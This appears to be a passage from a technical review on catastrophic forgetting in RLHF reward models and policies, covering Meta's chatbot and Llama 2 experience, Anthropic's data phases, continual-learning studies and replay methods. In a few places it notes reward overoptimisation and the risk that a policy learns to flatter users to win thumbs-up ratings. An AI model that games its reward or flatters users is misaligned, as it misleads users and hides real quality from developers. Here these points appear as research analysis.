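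In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the responses before the reward model scored them, so it could not reward emojis directly. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of policy training. They attribute the rise to the conversation histories used as prompts, since a language model tends to copy the style of earlier turns. The reward model might still have favored a chatty style that goes along with emojis, but a developer who saw only the rising count could easily have blamed the reward model for forgetting that people dislike too many emojis.

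### The failure of version 12

Version 12 was the clearest setback after the launch. Engagement breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%, while version 11 had raised them by 4.47% and 18.2%. Before releasing each version, Meta measured how often a reward model preferred its responses to the previous version's responses to the same prompts. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons on user traffic. Version 12 won 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic (conversations with Meta's own testers and annotators).

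Nie and colleagues describe these two numbers inconsistently. In the main text they present them as win rates on two sets of conversations, but in a figure caption they attribute them to reward models trained on the two sets. They diagnose overfitting to user traffic. Policy training had pushed the chatbot towards responses that the reward model had little basis for judging but still gave high scores.

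This is overoptimisation, which can happen without forgetting, and the low internal win rate is a reason to doubt that forgetting was the cause. On either reading, a reward model rated the older version higher in internal conversations. If the reward models had forgotten their earlier standards for such conversations, they would have been less likely to rate version 12 lower. The evidence is indirect, because the paper doesn't report how accurate any reward model was on old comparisons at the time of the failure.

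Afterwards, Meta treated a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and tried to keep them below 65%, ideally around 60%. Versions 13 to 15 kept to this limit and engagement improved again. Version 14 gained 8.8% in breadth and 11.2% in depth. Meta also cites the failure as a reason not to train the policy directly on models that predict user reactions, such as a thumbs up. Users often give a thumbs up at the end of a chat, when the chatbot is flattering them, so a policy trained on those predictions could learn to flatter.

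In another of Meta's experiments, recent data worked better. Starting from the same weights, the researchers trained one policy on prompts from conversations with the latest version and another on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a test on users, the first policy did better by 10.6% in engagement depth and 1.6% in breadth. Hu and colleagues found something similar with robots, where questions about recent behavior helped most. But Meta's experiment varied only the policy's prompts, not the comparisons used to train the reward model. Meta's results suggest training the policy on the newest prompts while still training the reward model on every comparison ever collected.

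### Llama 2 and the lost rhymes

Meta had already dealt with shifting data in an earlier chatbot, released in 2023. *Llama 2* describes 14 weekly batches of comparisons and warns that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly if it isn't trained on outputs from the latest policy. To keep the reward model current, Meta collected new comparisons before each round of policy training and added them to the existing data.

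The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first week to 249,356 in the last, for a total of 1,418,091. The first batch made up 0.4% of the total, compared with 7% if all the batches had been the same size. The first seven batches together made up about 20%. Early comparisons can therefore have very little influence even when a developer keeps all the data.

As the policy improved, annotators rated a much larger share of pairs "negligibly better" or "unsure" and a smaller share "significantly better". The query distribution was narrowing in a real project, though partly because Meta asked annotators to move from simple prompts to harder ones.

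Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict. The helpfulness model was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons plus an equal amount of data from its safety comparisons and public datasets. The safety model was trained on all of Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, with helpfulness comparisons making up 10% of the mixture. That 10% was especially useful when both responses were safe and the model had to rank them on other grounds.

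The public datasets contained outputs from other systems, so they weren't on-policy. Meta had used them to get started and kept them because they did no visible harm. The researchers hoped the data would help the reward models generalise and make their weaknesses harder for the policy to exploit. These comparisons might also protect against forgetting, since other chatbots still make mistakes that the current policy no longer makes, but Meta didn't test this.

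Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from every batch for testing, but the paper combines them into one test set for helpfulness and another for safety. The final models scored 63.2% on the helpfulness set and 64.5% on the safety set. A combined score is a poor way to detect forgetting, because if 14 batches contribute equally, a 14-point loss on one batch lowers the combined score by only one point.

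Even with separate scores for each batch, a lower score on a later batch could come from a larger share of near-ties. The final helpfulness model was right on 80.7% of the pairs with a significantly better response and on 54.7% of the near-ties. If a fifth of the pairs in a later batch were near-ties instead of pairs with a significantly better response, the same reward model's accuracy on that batch would be about 5 points lower.

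Llama 2 also provides a well-known example of forgetting. Version 3 of the policy was worse than earlier versions at writing poems that rhyme. The researchers noticed this by reading its output and suggested that research on forgetting might help explain it.

At the time, Meta trained its policies by rejection sampling. For each prompt, it sampled several responses from the latest policy, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and trained the next policy on the responses it kept. Meta had trained version 3 only on samples from version 2. It then added the best samples from all earlier versions, and reports that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures.

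The cause was probably the policy's training data rather than forgetting by the reward model. The reward model's comparisons had accumulated from week to week, while the policy's training examples had been replaced in each round. According to the paper, each new version also started from the base model, so version 3 lacked version 2's rhyming skill and had to learn it again from the poems version 2 had supplied. If few of those poems rhymed well, even a perfect reward model would have had few good examples to choose from.

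The evidence isn't conclusive, because Meta didn't test how well the reward model judged rhymes. Having it score good poems from version 1 and weaker ones from version 3 would have shown whether it still preferred the better poems. The remedy's success suggests that the problem lay in the policy's training rather than in the reward model, since the remedy changed the examples the policy learned from and, as far as the paper describes, nothing about how the reward model was trained.

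Meta took other precautions against regression. In the next round, annotators compared the new policy's responses with the previous policy's, which revealed any decline and added variety to the data. The safety team also kept prompts that had provoked unsafe responses in earlier tests and tried them on each new candidate. On average, a new version responded safely to 90% of them. A similar set of past failures, each pairing the bad response with a good one, would be a useful test for a reward model.

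*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used mainly the latest batches of comparisons for direct preference optimisation (DPO), so that the data would resemble the outputs of the policy in training. DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model. Leaving out older comparisons at this stage could make the policy forget some earlier preferences, but it wouldn't make a separate reward model forget them.

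### Anthropic's online training

In an earlier Anthropic project, the subject of the comparisons shifted sharply over a few months. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes three phases of data collection. Workers chose the better of two responses when the goal was helpfulness. When it was harmlessness, they tried to provoke the chatbot and chose the more harmful response, which the researchers treated as the worse one.

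| Phase | Source of most responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model without RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The best of several responses, usually 16, according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF policies, updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

Harmlessness comparisons went from almost half of the total to none because the researchers chose to stop collecting them, not because the policy had improved. But the effect on a reward model trained only on the latest phase would be much the same, since it would never see a harmful response rejected.

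Such a model might do worse than random guessing. The researchers found that reward models trained mainly on one of the two qualities were right much less than half the time on the other. This makes sense because when someone asks for help with a bank robbery, the more helpful answer is usually the more harmful one. Similarly, the two-weight model in the earlier example ranked old pairs backwards after training only on new ones.

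Anthropic avoided this by training its final reward model on all three phases. The model's accuracy was 74% on test comparisons from the base phase, 70% on those from rejection sampling and 67% on those from the online phase. These figures cover only the final model, so they don't show whether an earlier model was more accurate on the base phase. Anthropic says accuracy was lower on the later phases because it is harder to choose between two good responses. It also found that reward models were less accurate on pairs in which both responses had high scores.

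One controlled test compared two reward models, each trained on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. The first used comparisons only from the base phase, and the second drew equally from all three phases. Workers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second. With the amount of data held equal, the new comparisons therefore helped even though they replaced two thirds of the old ones. The test doesn't show how much the remaining base-phase comparisons contributed, because it didn't include a reward model trained only on the newest phase.

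Larger reward models were less affected by an uneven mixture of training data. When the researchers gave harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 52 billion. Tests on small reward models may therefore exaggerate what happens when old comparisons become a minor part of the data but don't disappear. A large model trained with no harmlessness comparisons would still have to infer from helpfulness comparisons alone which requests the chatbot should refuse.

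## Studies of policies that lose earlier abilities

Llama 2 probably got worse at rhyming because of the policy's own training rather than its reward model. This is hard to establish in a chatbot because both models change from round to round. The cause is easier to isolate when a program scores the policy by checking each answer against a known solution. The program applies the same standard throughout, so if the policy gets worse at something it used to do well, forgetting in a reward model can't be the cause.

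Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter math model with such a checker until it solved 73.0% of MATH500 problems. They then trained it to imitate 25,000 programming answers. Its programming score rose from 57.1% to 62.5%, but its math score fell to 42.3%. A developer who saw a similar drop between two rounds of RLHF might well suspect the reward model, but this drop occurred in a training stage that used no reward.

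Their remedy, FRPO, changes the first stage. It maximises the lowest average reward that any policy within a set KL divergence of the current one would get, which is roughly the same as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{1}{2\lambda}\mathrm{Var}(r)$$

This favours policies that succeed consistently over those that mix very good and very bad answers. With $\lambda = 2$, the math score after the same programming stage was 64.5%, and the programming score was almost unchanged at 62.4%.

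### Why reinforcement learning forgets less than imitation

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a policy to imitate given answers. They taught a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to do math, answer science questions or use software tools, and taught a robot model to pick up a can. For the language models they used GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

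They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, covering areas such as common sense, factual knowledge and programming. Because they had trained dozens of models with different settings, they could compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the benchmark scores almost unchanged. SFT reached similar performance on the new task only with substantial losses on the benchmarks, most of all in math.

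To find out why, they used a small network that had learned to label pictures of digits and clothes. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about clothes. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different behaviors could earn a perfect score.

Suppose that before this training, given an even digit, the network assigns a probability of 16% to each of the five even labels and 4% to each of the five odd labels. Reinforcement learning only has to remove the probability on the odd labels, which can leave each even label at 20%. SFT on data that label every even digit "0" has to move all the probability to that label. Both methods reach perfect accuracy, but the KL divergence from the original behavior is 0.22 for reinforcement learning and 1.83 for SFT.

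In the experiment, a curve based on this divergence explained 93% of the variation in forgetting. The divergence in the other direction, from the original policy to the trained one, explained 96%. The size of the change in the weights explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. For the language models, the divergence on the new task explained 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues also ran SFT on labels drawn from the perfect policy closest to the starting policy. This version forgot even less than reinforcement learning, so the advantage seems to come from staying close to the starting policy. They prove that reinforcement learning with a success-or-failure reward ends at the closest perfect policy, but the proof assumes conditions that neural networks don't generally meet.

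In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. The new tasks were instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and a number puzzle (Countdown). A larger Llama model wrote the SFT answers. The table shows changes in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model | New task | SFT: gain | SFT: average loss on other tasks | GRPO: gain | GRPO: average loss on other tasks |
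|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

They credit on-policy data for the difference. GRPO trains on answers that the current policy has just written, so each update shifts probability among answers the policy already gives. Removing the KL penalty had little effect, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Policies trained with a simpler method that doesn't compare answers within a group also forgot little, though they learned much less.

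The training data don't have to be perfectly fresh to limit forgetting. SFT on correct answers that the original policy had written still caused severe forgetting. But when the policy wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts and trained on those, it forgot little or nothing and still matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new task. Many developers run RLHF in a similar way, with a batch of new outputs in every round.

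Chen and colleagues are less convinced that KL divergence predicts forgetting. They found a correlation of 0.52 between the two across their two smallest models, three tasks and three training methods. When trained on MMLU, for example, the 1-billion-parameter Llama lost 34.6 points on other tasks at a divergence of 39.3 but 28.9 points at 48.4. They estimated each divergence from 100 examples, which may have weakened the correlation.

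Their simulations also suggest a limit to the protection. They represented a policy as a curve with two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Training in the style of reinforcement learning moved the second hump to its target and left the first largely intact. As they placed the target further away, the first hump began to degrade.

### When reinforcement learning forgets too

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier tests were too easy because a model that saw similar material in pretraining may retain a skill it would otherwise lose. Their benchmark, MRCL, therefore uses recent tasks on which the starting models did poorly. A model that reads both images and text learns five of these tasks in order: medical images, finding the shortest path across a grid, geometry, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts.

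The rewards again came from fixed rules, which checked the answer and penalised very short responses. With GSPO, a later variant of GRPO, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 86% on the path-finding task. Its score on that task fell to 60% after training on geometry and 40% after jigsaws, and finished at 43%.

The table shows results for that model. The backward transfer figures are calculated from the paper's accuracy tables, using the same formula as for reward models.

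| Method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy at the end | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | −28.1 points |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | −13.6 points |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | −8.2 points |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | −17.7 points |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | −3.0 points |

As in the other studies, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT, but it still caused a lot. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the SFT models answered directly while the others wrote out their reasoning first. The model also lost general abilities, with its average on 11 outside benchmarks falling from 59.5% to 53.1% after GRPO, 50.9% after GSPO and 44.9% after SFT.

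Luo and colleagues blame the place where the usual KL penalty is measured. They prove a bound on how much a policy can lose on an old task:

$$\big|\eta_{\text{old}}(\tilde\pi) - \eta_{\text{old}}(\pi)\big| \;\le\; B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde\pi \,\|\, \pi)}$$

Here $\eta_{\text{old}}$ is the average reward on the old task, $\tilde\pi$ is the policy just after learning it, and $\pi$ is the policy now. $B$ is the range of possible rewards and $H$ is the maximum length of an answer in tokens. The last factor is the average KL divergence per token over $\tilde\pi$'s answers to the old task's prompts.

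For rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of 200 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 per token limits the loss to 0.1. At 0.01 per token the limit is 1, which is the largest possible loss and so no guarantee. More importantly, the usual penalty covers only the prompts in the current round of training. If that round includes financial charts but not path-finding, a policy can stay close to its earlier behavior on the charts and drift badly on path-finding without increasing the penalty.

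The bound supports that argument, but the results are less unfavorable to the penalty than Luo and colleagues suggest. They say it fails to reduce forgetting and makes new tasks harder to learn. In their tables, GRPO lost less with the penalty than without it, on both the 4-billion-parameter model and a 2-billion-parameter one (8.1 points against 14.5). This is partly because a policy that learns less has less to forget. The smaller model reached only 26% on path-finding with the penalty, against 55% without it. By the end, the penalty had raised average accuracy on the larger model and lowered it on the smaller one.

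The paper's own method, CPO, adds a different penalty to GSPO. After each task, it marks the weights that changed most (2.5% of all weights in the 4-billion-parameter model) and discourages later changes to them. Protecting randomly chosen weights instead gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, barely better than GSPO alone. CPO's benefit was smaller on the 2-billion-parameter model, where it finished at 53.8% and GSPO at 49.9%.

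In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues compared many runs that started from the same model and learned the same task. Runs that changed more on the new task generally changed more elsewhere too. This correlation helps a developer choose between runs, but it can't rule out the loss of a particular skill, and penalizing change on new prompts still guarantees nothing about old ones.

All of these experiments move a policy from one task to another, whereas rounds of RLHF often reuse similar prompts. A chatbot that keeps answering requests for poems keeps practicing rhyme, so it should be less likely to lose the skill. But practice helps only if the reward model still scores good rhymes higher than bad ones, so whether the policy keeps an ability can depend on the reward model.

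### Why a reward model doesn't get the same protection

Training a reward model on on-policy comparisons may not protect it from forgetting, even if on-policy training protects the policy. The comparisons are called on-policy because the policy generated the outputs being compared. The reward model produces neither the outputs nor the labels. It is trained by supervised learning to fit labels from another source, however far they are from its current predictions.

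A policy benefits from having many acceptable answers, because it can learn the ones closest to what it already does. For a reward model, only one prediction minimizes the loss on each comparison. If 12% of people prefer the longer of two answers, that prediction is 12%, though different weights can produce it.

In the earlier two-weight model, training on new comparisons alone and training on old and new together led to the same predictions for new pairs, so the KL divergence on those pairs was 1.52 in both cases. Only training on new comparisons alone made the model forget the old pairs. KL divergence predicted forgetting well for policies, but in this example it can't distinguish a reward model that forgot from one that didn't.

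One of the experiments in *RL's Razor* comes closer to reward-model training. Besides SFT and reinforcement learning, Shenfeld and colleagues tested SimPO, which trains a policy on pairs of answers with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_c|x) - \log\pi(y_r|x) - 1\big)$$

SimPO uses the reward model's loss with the log-probability of an answer in place of its score, and the preferred answer must lead by a margin of 1. The pairs came from fixed data and another model's mistakes. On science questions, SimPO's trade-off between learning and forgetting resembled that of SFT, so learning from rejected answers gave the policy no extra protection against forgetting. The result is only suggestive for reward models, because SimPO changes the probabilities of whole answers, while a reward model produces a single score.

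Fresh outputs from the policy can even increase a reward model's risk of forgetting. Training on them keeps a policy close to its current behavior, but they may be unlike anything in the reward model's earlier comparisons, and they contain fewer of the old faults. This argument would be weaker for a judge that writes out its verdicts and learns from them by reinforcement learning, because it would be training on its own outputs.

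### When the policy is also the reward model

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the policy's own probabilities supply an implicit score, so the question of which network forgot no longer arises in the same way. If each round uses the previous policy as its reference, the score in round $t$ is, apart from a constant for each prompt,

$$r_t(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_t(y|x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y|x)}$$

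This makes forgetting easy to mismeasure. At the start of a round, the policy and its reference are identical, so every output has a score of zero. If the first round makes insults much rarer and the second doesn't change their probability, the second round's score for an insult is zero even though nothing has been forgotten. The scores from all rounds add up to $\beta\log(\pi_t/\pi_0)$, so a developer should test old comparisons with the original policy $\pi_0$ as the reference. If accuracy falls on that test, the policy has shifted probability from preferred answers towards rejected ones, and the implicit reward model has forgotten by the same amount.

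In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds of DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, starting with comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. After each round, the policy wrote new answers and a gold reward model ranked them. Fu and Xue then reversed a fixed share of the labels at random to imitate annotators' mistakes. The table shows how often another language model preferred the trained policy's answers to those of the policy before DPO.

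| Method | Labels reversed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| Standard DPO | 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| Standard DPO | 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| TPMM-DPO | 0% | 58.2% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| TPMM-DPO | 10% | 56.8% | 62.9% | 68.4% |

Standard DPO got worse in the third round only when some labels were wrong. With 10% of labels reversed, it dropped 1.8 points on a test of 1,000 prompts, which could be chance, but on prompts from a different dataset its win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1%. The runs with correct labels kept improving, which suggests that narrower comparisons alone were not enough to cause a general decline within three rounds.

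Fu and Xue attribute the decline to errors that build up because each flawed policy becomes the next reference. Their method, TPMM-DPO, builds the reference by averaging the weights of all the policies so far, in proportions learned from preference data. With 10% of labels reversed, a simple average reached 63.7% in the third round and the learned proportions reached 68.4%. Including earlier policies in the average could preserve old preferences as well as dilute recent errors. The paper doesn't report accuracy on earlier rounds' comparisons, so these two effects can't be separated. However, the method also improved results when the labels were correct, which suggests that diluting errors isn't the whole explanation.

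### An experiment to separate the causes

The direct way to test whether a reward model caused a regression is to run the same policy training with two reward models, one that has forgotten the old comparisons and one that hasn't. But it is hard to make the two models alike in every other respect.

Suppose there have been four rounds of 1,000 comparisons each. The cumulative reward model trains on all 4,000. To match the amount of data, the forgetful model should also train on 4,000, all comparing outputs of the latest policy, so the researchers need 3,000 extra comparisons from the last round. These are easy to get with a gold reward model supplying the labels.

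The forgetful model would then probably be better at judging current outputs, which could hide the harm from forgetting. To avoid this, the researchers could save copies of both models throughout training and pick two with equal accuracy on held-out current comparisons. They should also rescale the scores so that both models' scores for current outputs have the same spread, because larger gaps between scores change a policy more. Finally, they need to confirm that the forgetful model is less accurate on the old comparisons, since otherwise the experiment can't test the effect of forgetting.

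Both policy runs would use the same starting weights, prompts, KL penalty and number of steps, and would be repeated over several random seeds. Fixing the starting weights is essential because Wolf and colleagues found that the starting policy alone could determine whether later rounds succeeded. The gold model would score the finished policies, and old faults would be counted separately. If the policy trained with the cumulative model loses 3 points on an old ability and the other policy loses 10, forgetting in the reward model accounts for about 7 of those 10 points, and the remaining 3 have some other cause.

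The comparison is worth running with both the original policy and the previous one as the reference. In the earlier chatbot example, forgetting half the penalty for insults would mean about 33 insults in 1,000 replies instead of 5 if the reference is the original policy, but only about 6 in 10,000 instead of 1 if it is the previous policy. A test that easily detects the first difference could miss the second.

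Two experiments described earlier include parts of this design. Marta and colleagues compared robot reward models trained with and without the old comparisons, but the models trained with them had far more data, and the judge's goal had changed. Wolf and colleagues matched their latest-only and fixed-size reward models for amount of data, but not for accuracy on current outputs.

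## Replaying stored comparisons

Meta trained each new reward model on every comparison it had collected. Replay takes much less computation but gives less protection against forgetting. Developers start from the previous reward model's weights and train on the new comparisons together with a sample of old ones, which they store in a buffer.

In the two-weight model of the long-winded chatbot, replaying even a small sample of the old comparisons is enough. The weights 2 and −4 fit both the old and the new comparisons, so training that runs long enough will reach them with any share of replay above zero. A small share takes longer because the new comparisons first lower $w_1$, and the old ones then raise it at a speed roughly proportional to their share. If developers stop training early, the old judgement could be only partly restored.

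*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review of the field, suggests that replaying small samples can work in larger networks too because learning something is usually harder than retaining it. But Munos and colleagues proved that if no set of scores fits everyone's choices, the best-fitting scores depend on which outputs the comparisons cover. In that case, the share of replayed comparisons also affects which scores the model ends up with.

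### What to store and what replay costs

Each entry in the buffer needs the prompt, both outputs and the person's choice. The date, the version of the annotation guidelines and any faults the annotator marked are also worth storing, because they help later in deciding what to replay. At 5 kilobytes each, the 1.4 million comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2 would take up only about 7 gigabytes.

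Computation is the larger burden. The table covers 15 rounds, each with $N$ new comparisons and one pass over the data. From the second round on, the replay method adds one old comparison for every new one.

| Method | Examples in round 15 | Total for 15 rounds | Total if $N$ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | $N$ | $15N$ | 150,000 |
| Equal parts new and replayed | $2N$ | $N + 14 \times 2N = 29N$ | 290,000 |
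| Cumulative retraining | $15N$ | $(1 + 2 + \dots + 15)N = 120N$ | 1,200,000 |

Replay takes about twice as much compute as training on the latest round alone, regardless of the number of rounds, while the compute for cumulative retraining grows with the square of the number of rounds. The newest comparisons make up half the data in round 15 with replay, but only a fifteenth with cumulative retraining. If the developers draw the old half at random from all earlier rounds, a first-round comparison appears in training about four times over the 15 rounds, instead of 15 times with cumulative retraining.

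This is enough only if the reward model keeps its previous weights. A model that is trained from scratch in round 15 has to learn everything from $2N$ examples. That is closer to training on the fixed-size sample that Wolf and colleagues found only slightly better than the latest round alone.

Replaying all past data doesn't guarantee that a model retains what it learned from that data. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) analyses this kind of full replay and finds that task order still matters, and that learning the tasks with the clearest signal first can help prevent forgetting. RLHF tends to follow that order, since later comparisons are more often between responses of similar quality.

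### Choosing which comparisons to keep

Developers who can keep every comparison can draw a new random sample in each round. If the buffer has a fixed size, for example because the company limits how much user data it retains, developers need a rule for choosing which comparisons to keep. Designing this rule is difficult because nobody knows in advance how many comparisons will arrive.

Reservoir sampling solves this. Vitter, in *Random Sampling with a Reservoir*, describes a simple version that he credits to Alan Waterman. For a buffer with $n$ places, it works as follows:

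1. Put the first $n$ comparisons in the buffer.
2. When comparison number $t$ arrives, with $t$ greater than $n$, draw a random whole number from 1 to $t$.
3. If the number is $n$ or less, put the new comparison in that place and discard the one that was there. Otherwise, leave the buffer unchanged.

A comparison that doesn't enter the buffer still takes part in training in its own round.

At every point, each comparison so far has the same chance of being in the buffer. Suppose that after $t$ comparisons this chance is $n/t$. The next comparison enters with probability $n/(t+1)$. An earlier one loses its place only if the new one enters and takes that particular place, which has probability $\frac{n}{t+1} \times \frac{1}{n} = \frac{1}{t+1}$. The chance that an earlier comparison is in the buffer after this step is therefore

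$$\frac{n}{t}\left(1 - \frac{1}{t+1}\right) = \frac{n}{t} \times \frac{t}{t+1} = \frac{n}{t+1}$$

Under reservoir sampling, every comparison seen so far has the same chance of being in the buffer. This is true when the buffer first fills up, since it then holds every comparison. It stays true after each later step because an earlier comparison's chance of still being in the buffer equals the new comparison's chance of entering. With 1,000 places, the 5,000th comparison has a 20% chance of entering, and after 10,000 comparisons each has a 10% chance of being in the buffer.

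A developer may not always want every comparison to have an equal chance of being kept. A reservoir of 10,000 comparisons drawn from Llama 2's weekly batches would contain only about 39 from the first week. Examples of rare faults can disappear entirely. Suppose 20 of the first 10,000 comparisons involve invented citations. A reservoir of 1,000 would hold about two of them, with a 12% chance of holding none. After 150,000 comparisons, if no more such cases had arrived, the chance of holding none would be 87%. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) reports that a small reservoir can also lose whole classes of image in image recognition.

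The usual remedy is to reserve places in the buffer, typically an equal number for each past task or class, according to *Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (2022). A reward model's buffer could be split into smaller reservoirs, one for each known fault and one for everything else. A citation reservoir with 100 places would keep all 20 comparisons. This helps only with faults that someone has noticed and labelled, as Meta's annotators did with needless refusals.

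Another approach is to keep the cases that a model gets wrong. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) does this while training a model that responds to prompts and a critic that judges the responses. Failed cases join the back of a queue, and later training batches take cases from the front. Cases that the models now handle correctly leave the queue, and those they fail again return to the back. This concentrates training on cases the models haven't learned, but it is poorly suited to preventing forgetting, because a comparison leaves the queue once the critic judges it well and can't return if the critic later forgets it.

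### Evidence that mixing helps

An early demonstration of replay came from reinforcement learning, where the memory held a policy's experience instead of comparisons. In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) trained a network by repeatedly cycling through three tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D game environments. Their method, CLEAR (unrelated to the image benchmark of that name), mixes new experience with replayed experience and penalises the network for departing from its earlier outputs.

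The table shows the average score over all of training, so a network that forgets a task between turns scores lower. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Training | Exploring | Collecting objects | Using keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| One network, no replay | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| CLEAR, 25% replay | 30.3 | 7.8 | 17.9 |
| CLEAR, 50% replay | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
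| CLEAR, 100% replay | 31.1 | 7.5 | 13.4 |
| 50% replay, no penalty on changed outputs | 28.7 | 7.8 | 16.6 |

Without replay, the network scored 55% to 62% of what separate networks scored. With half replay, it scored at least 91% on every task by the same measure. When Rolnick and colleagues trained one network on all three tasks at once, it did about as well as the separate networks, so neither incompatible tasks nor limited capacity explains the low scores without replay.

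Buffer size mattered little. A reservoir of 5 million frames, from a run of 900 million, gave scores of 30.3, 8.0 and 18.1, with slightly more forgetting. Rolnick and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to the small sample because it trained on the same examples so often. A reward model that replays a few hundred comparisons in every round could overfit in the same way.

In a more recent study at Airbnb, *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 40 customer support staff annotated a language model's suggestions while they worked, covering more than 5,000 cases. Staff chose between two suggested replies, recorded whether they used one, and marked which help documents were relevant. Airbnb used these annotations to retrain the models that find documents, rank them and write replies.

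Zhao and colleagues then compared two ways of continuing training from the previous weights. Mixing old and new annotations raised precision at 8, the share of the top eight documents that are relevant, by 8% on historical data and 4% on recent data relative to training on new annotations alone. The gain on recent data is more surprising, since forgetting older cases shouldn't affect it much. They credit the mixture with reducing overfitting. The best proportions differed by model. The reply-writing model trained on equal parts old and new data, while the ranking model did best with one part old to two parts new.

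The reported comparison tested document search, not a reward model, though Airbnb used a model trained on staff preferences to help grade the replies. The paper doesn't report whether the two training sets were the same size, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

### How much to replay

Too much replay can slow learning. Rolnick and colleagues tested this by inserting a fourth task at different points in the cycle. When half the training data were new, the network learned the task equally well however late it appeared. When all the data came from the buffer, the network did worse the later the task appeared, because the buffer was fuller by then and the task made up a smaller share of it.

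In Meta's CharacterFlywheel, staleness reduced reward model accuracy far more than forgetting did, so a method that prevented forgetting by slowing the learning of new comparisons could easily do more harm than good. The simplest precaution is to add old comparisons to a full set of new ones, as in the $29N$ calculation, instead of replacing some of the new ones. *Beyond Reward Scoring* sets a target share for replay but reserves at least one place in each batch for new data.

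Recent methods adjust the share during training. *Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation* (2026) describes a method for models that outline the heart in ultrasound images. The method measures performance on earlier tasks after every pass through the data. If performance falls below its previous best, the method gives replay more weight in the next pass, up to a fixed limit. Developers could do the same with a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons kept from each round.

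Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, go further by choosing individual examples. They adapt general language models to legal or German text while replaying general text. They score each replay candidate by the current model's loss on it minus the original model's loss, which measures how much the model has forgotten. They score each new candidate by the current model's loss minus the loss of a model already trained on the new text, which measures how much remains to learn. The model then trains on the highest-scoring half of the candidates. At first the model has forgotten nothing, so new text fills the batch, and the share of replayed text grows as the model forgets.

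When a 12-billion-parameter model learned legal text with the method, its loss on general text rose by 0.071. With a fixed 10% replay share, the model learned the legal text equally well, but its loss on general text rose by 0.125. In the German experiment, the method reached a replay share of 24% without anyone setting it, and concentrated on the kinds of text that the model was forgetting most.

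The same idea would suit a reward model. Suppose a comparison involving an insult had a loss of 0.13 when the reward model learned it, and the loss has risen to 0.69 because the model now gives both responses the same score. Its replay score would be the increase, 0.56. An old comparison that the model still judges as well as it did then would have a replay score of zero and could be replayed later. This takes extra computation, because the model has to evaluate twice as many candidates as it trains on, and the developers first have to train the second reference model.

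### Storing the old scores as well

A person's choice shows which option is better but not by how much. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* proposes storing the model's earlier outputs, which contain more information. Its method, DER++, trains jointly on the new data, the labels of buffered examples and the outputs the model gave for buffered examples when they were stored.

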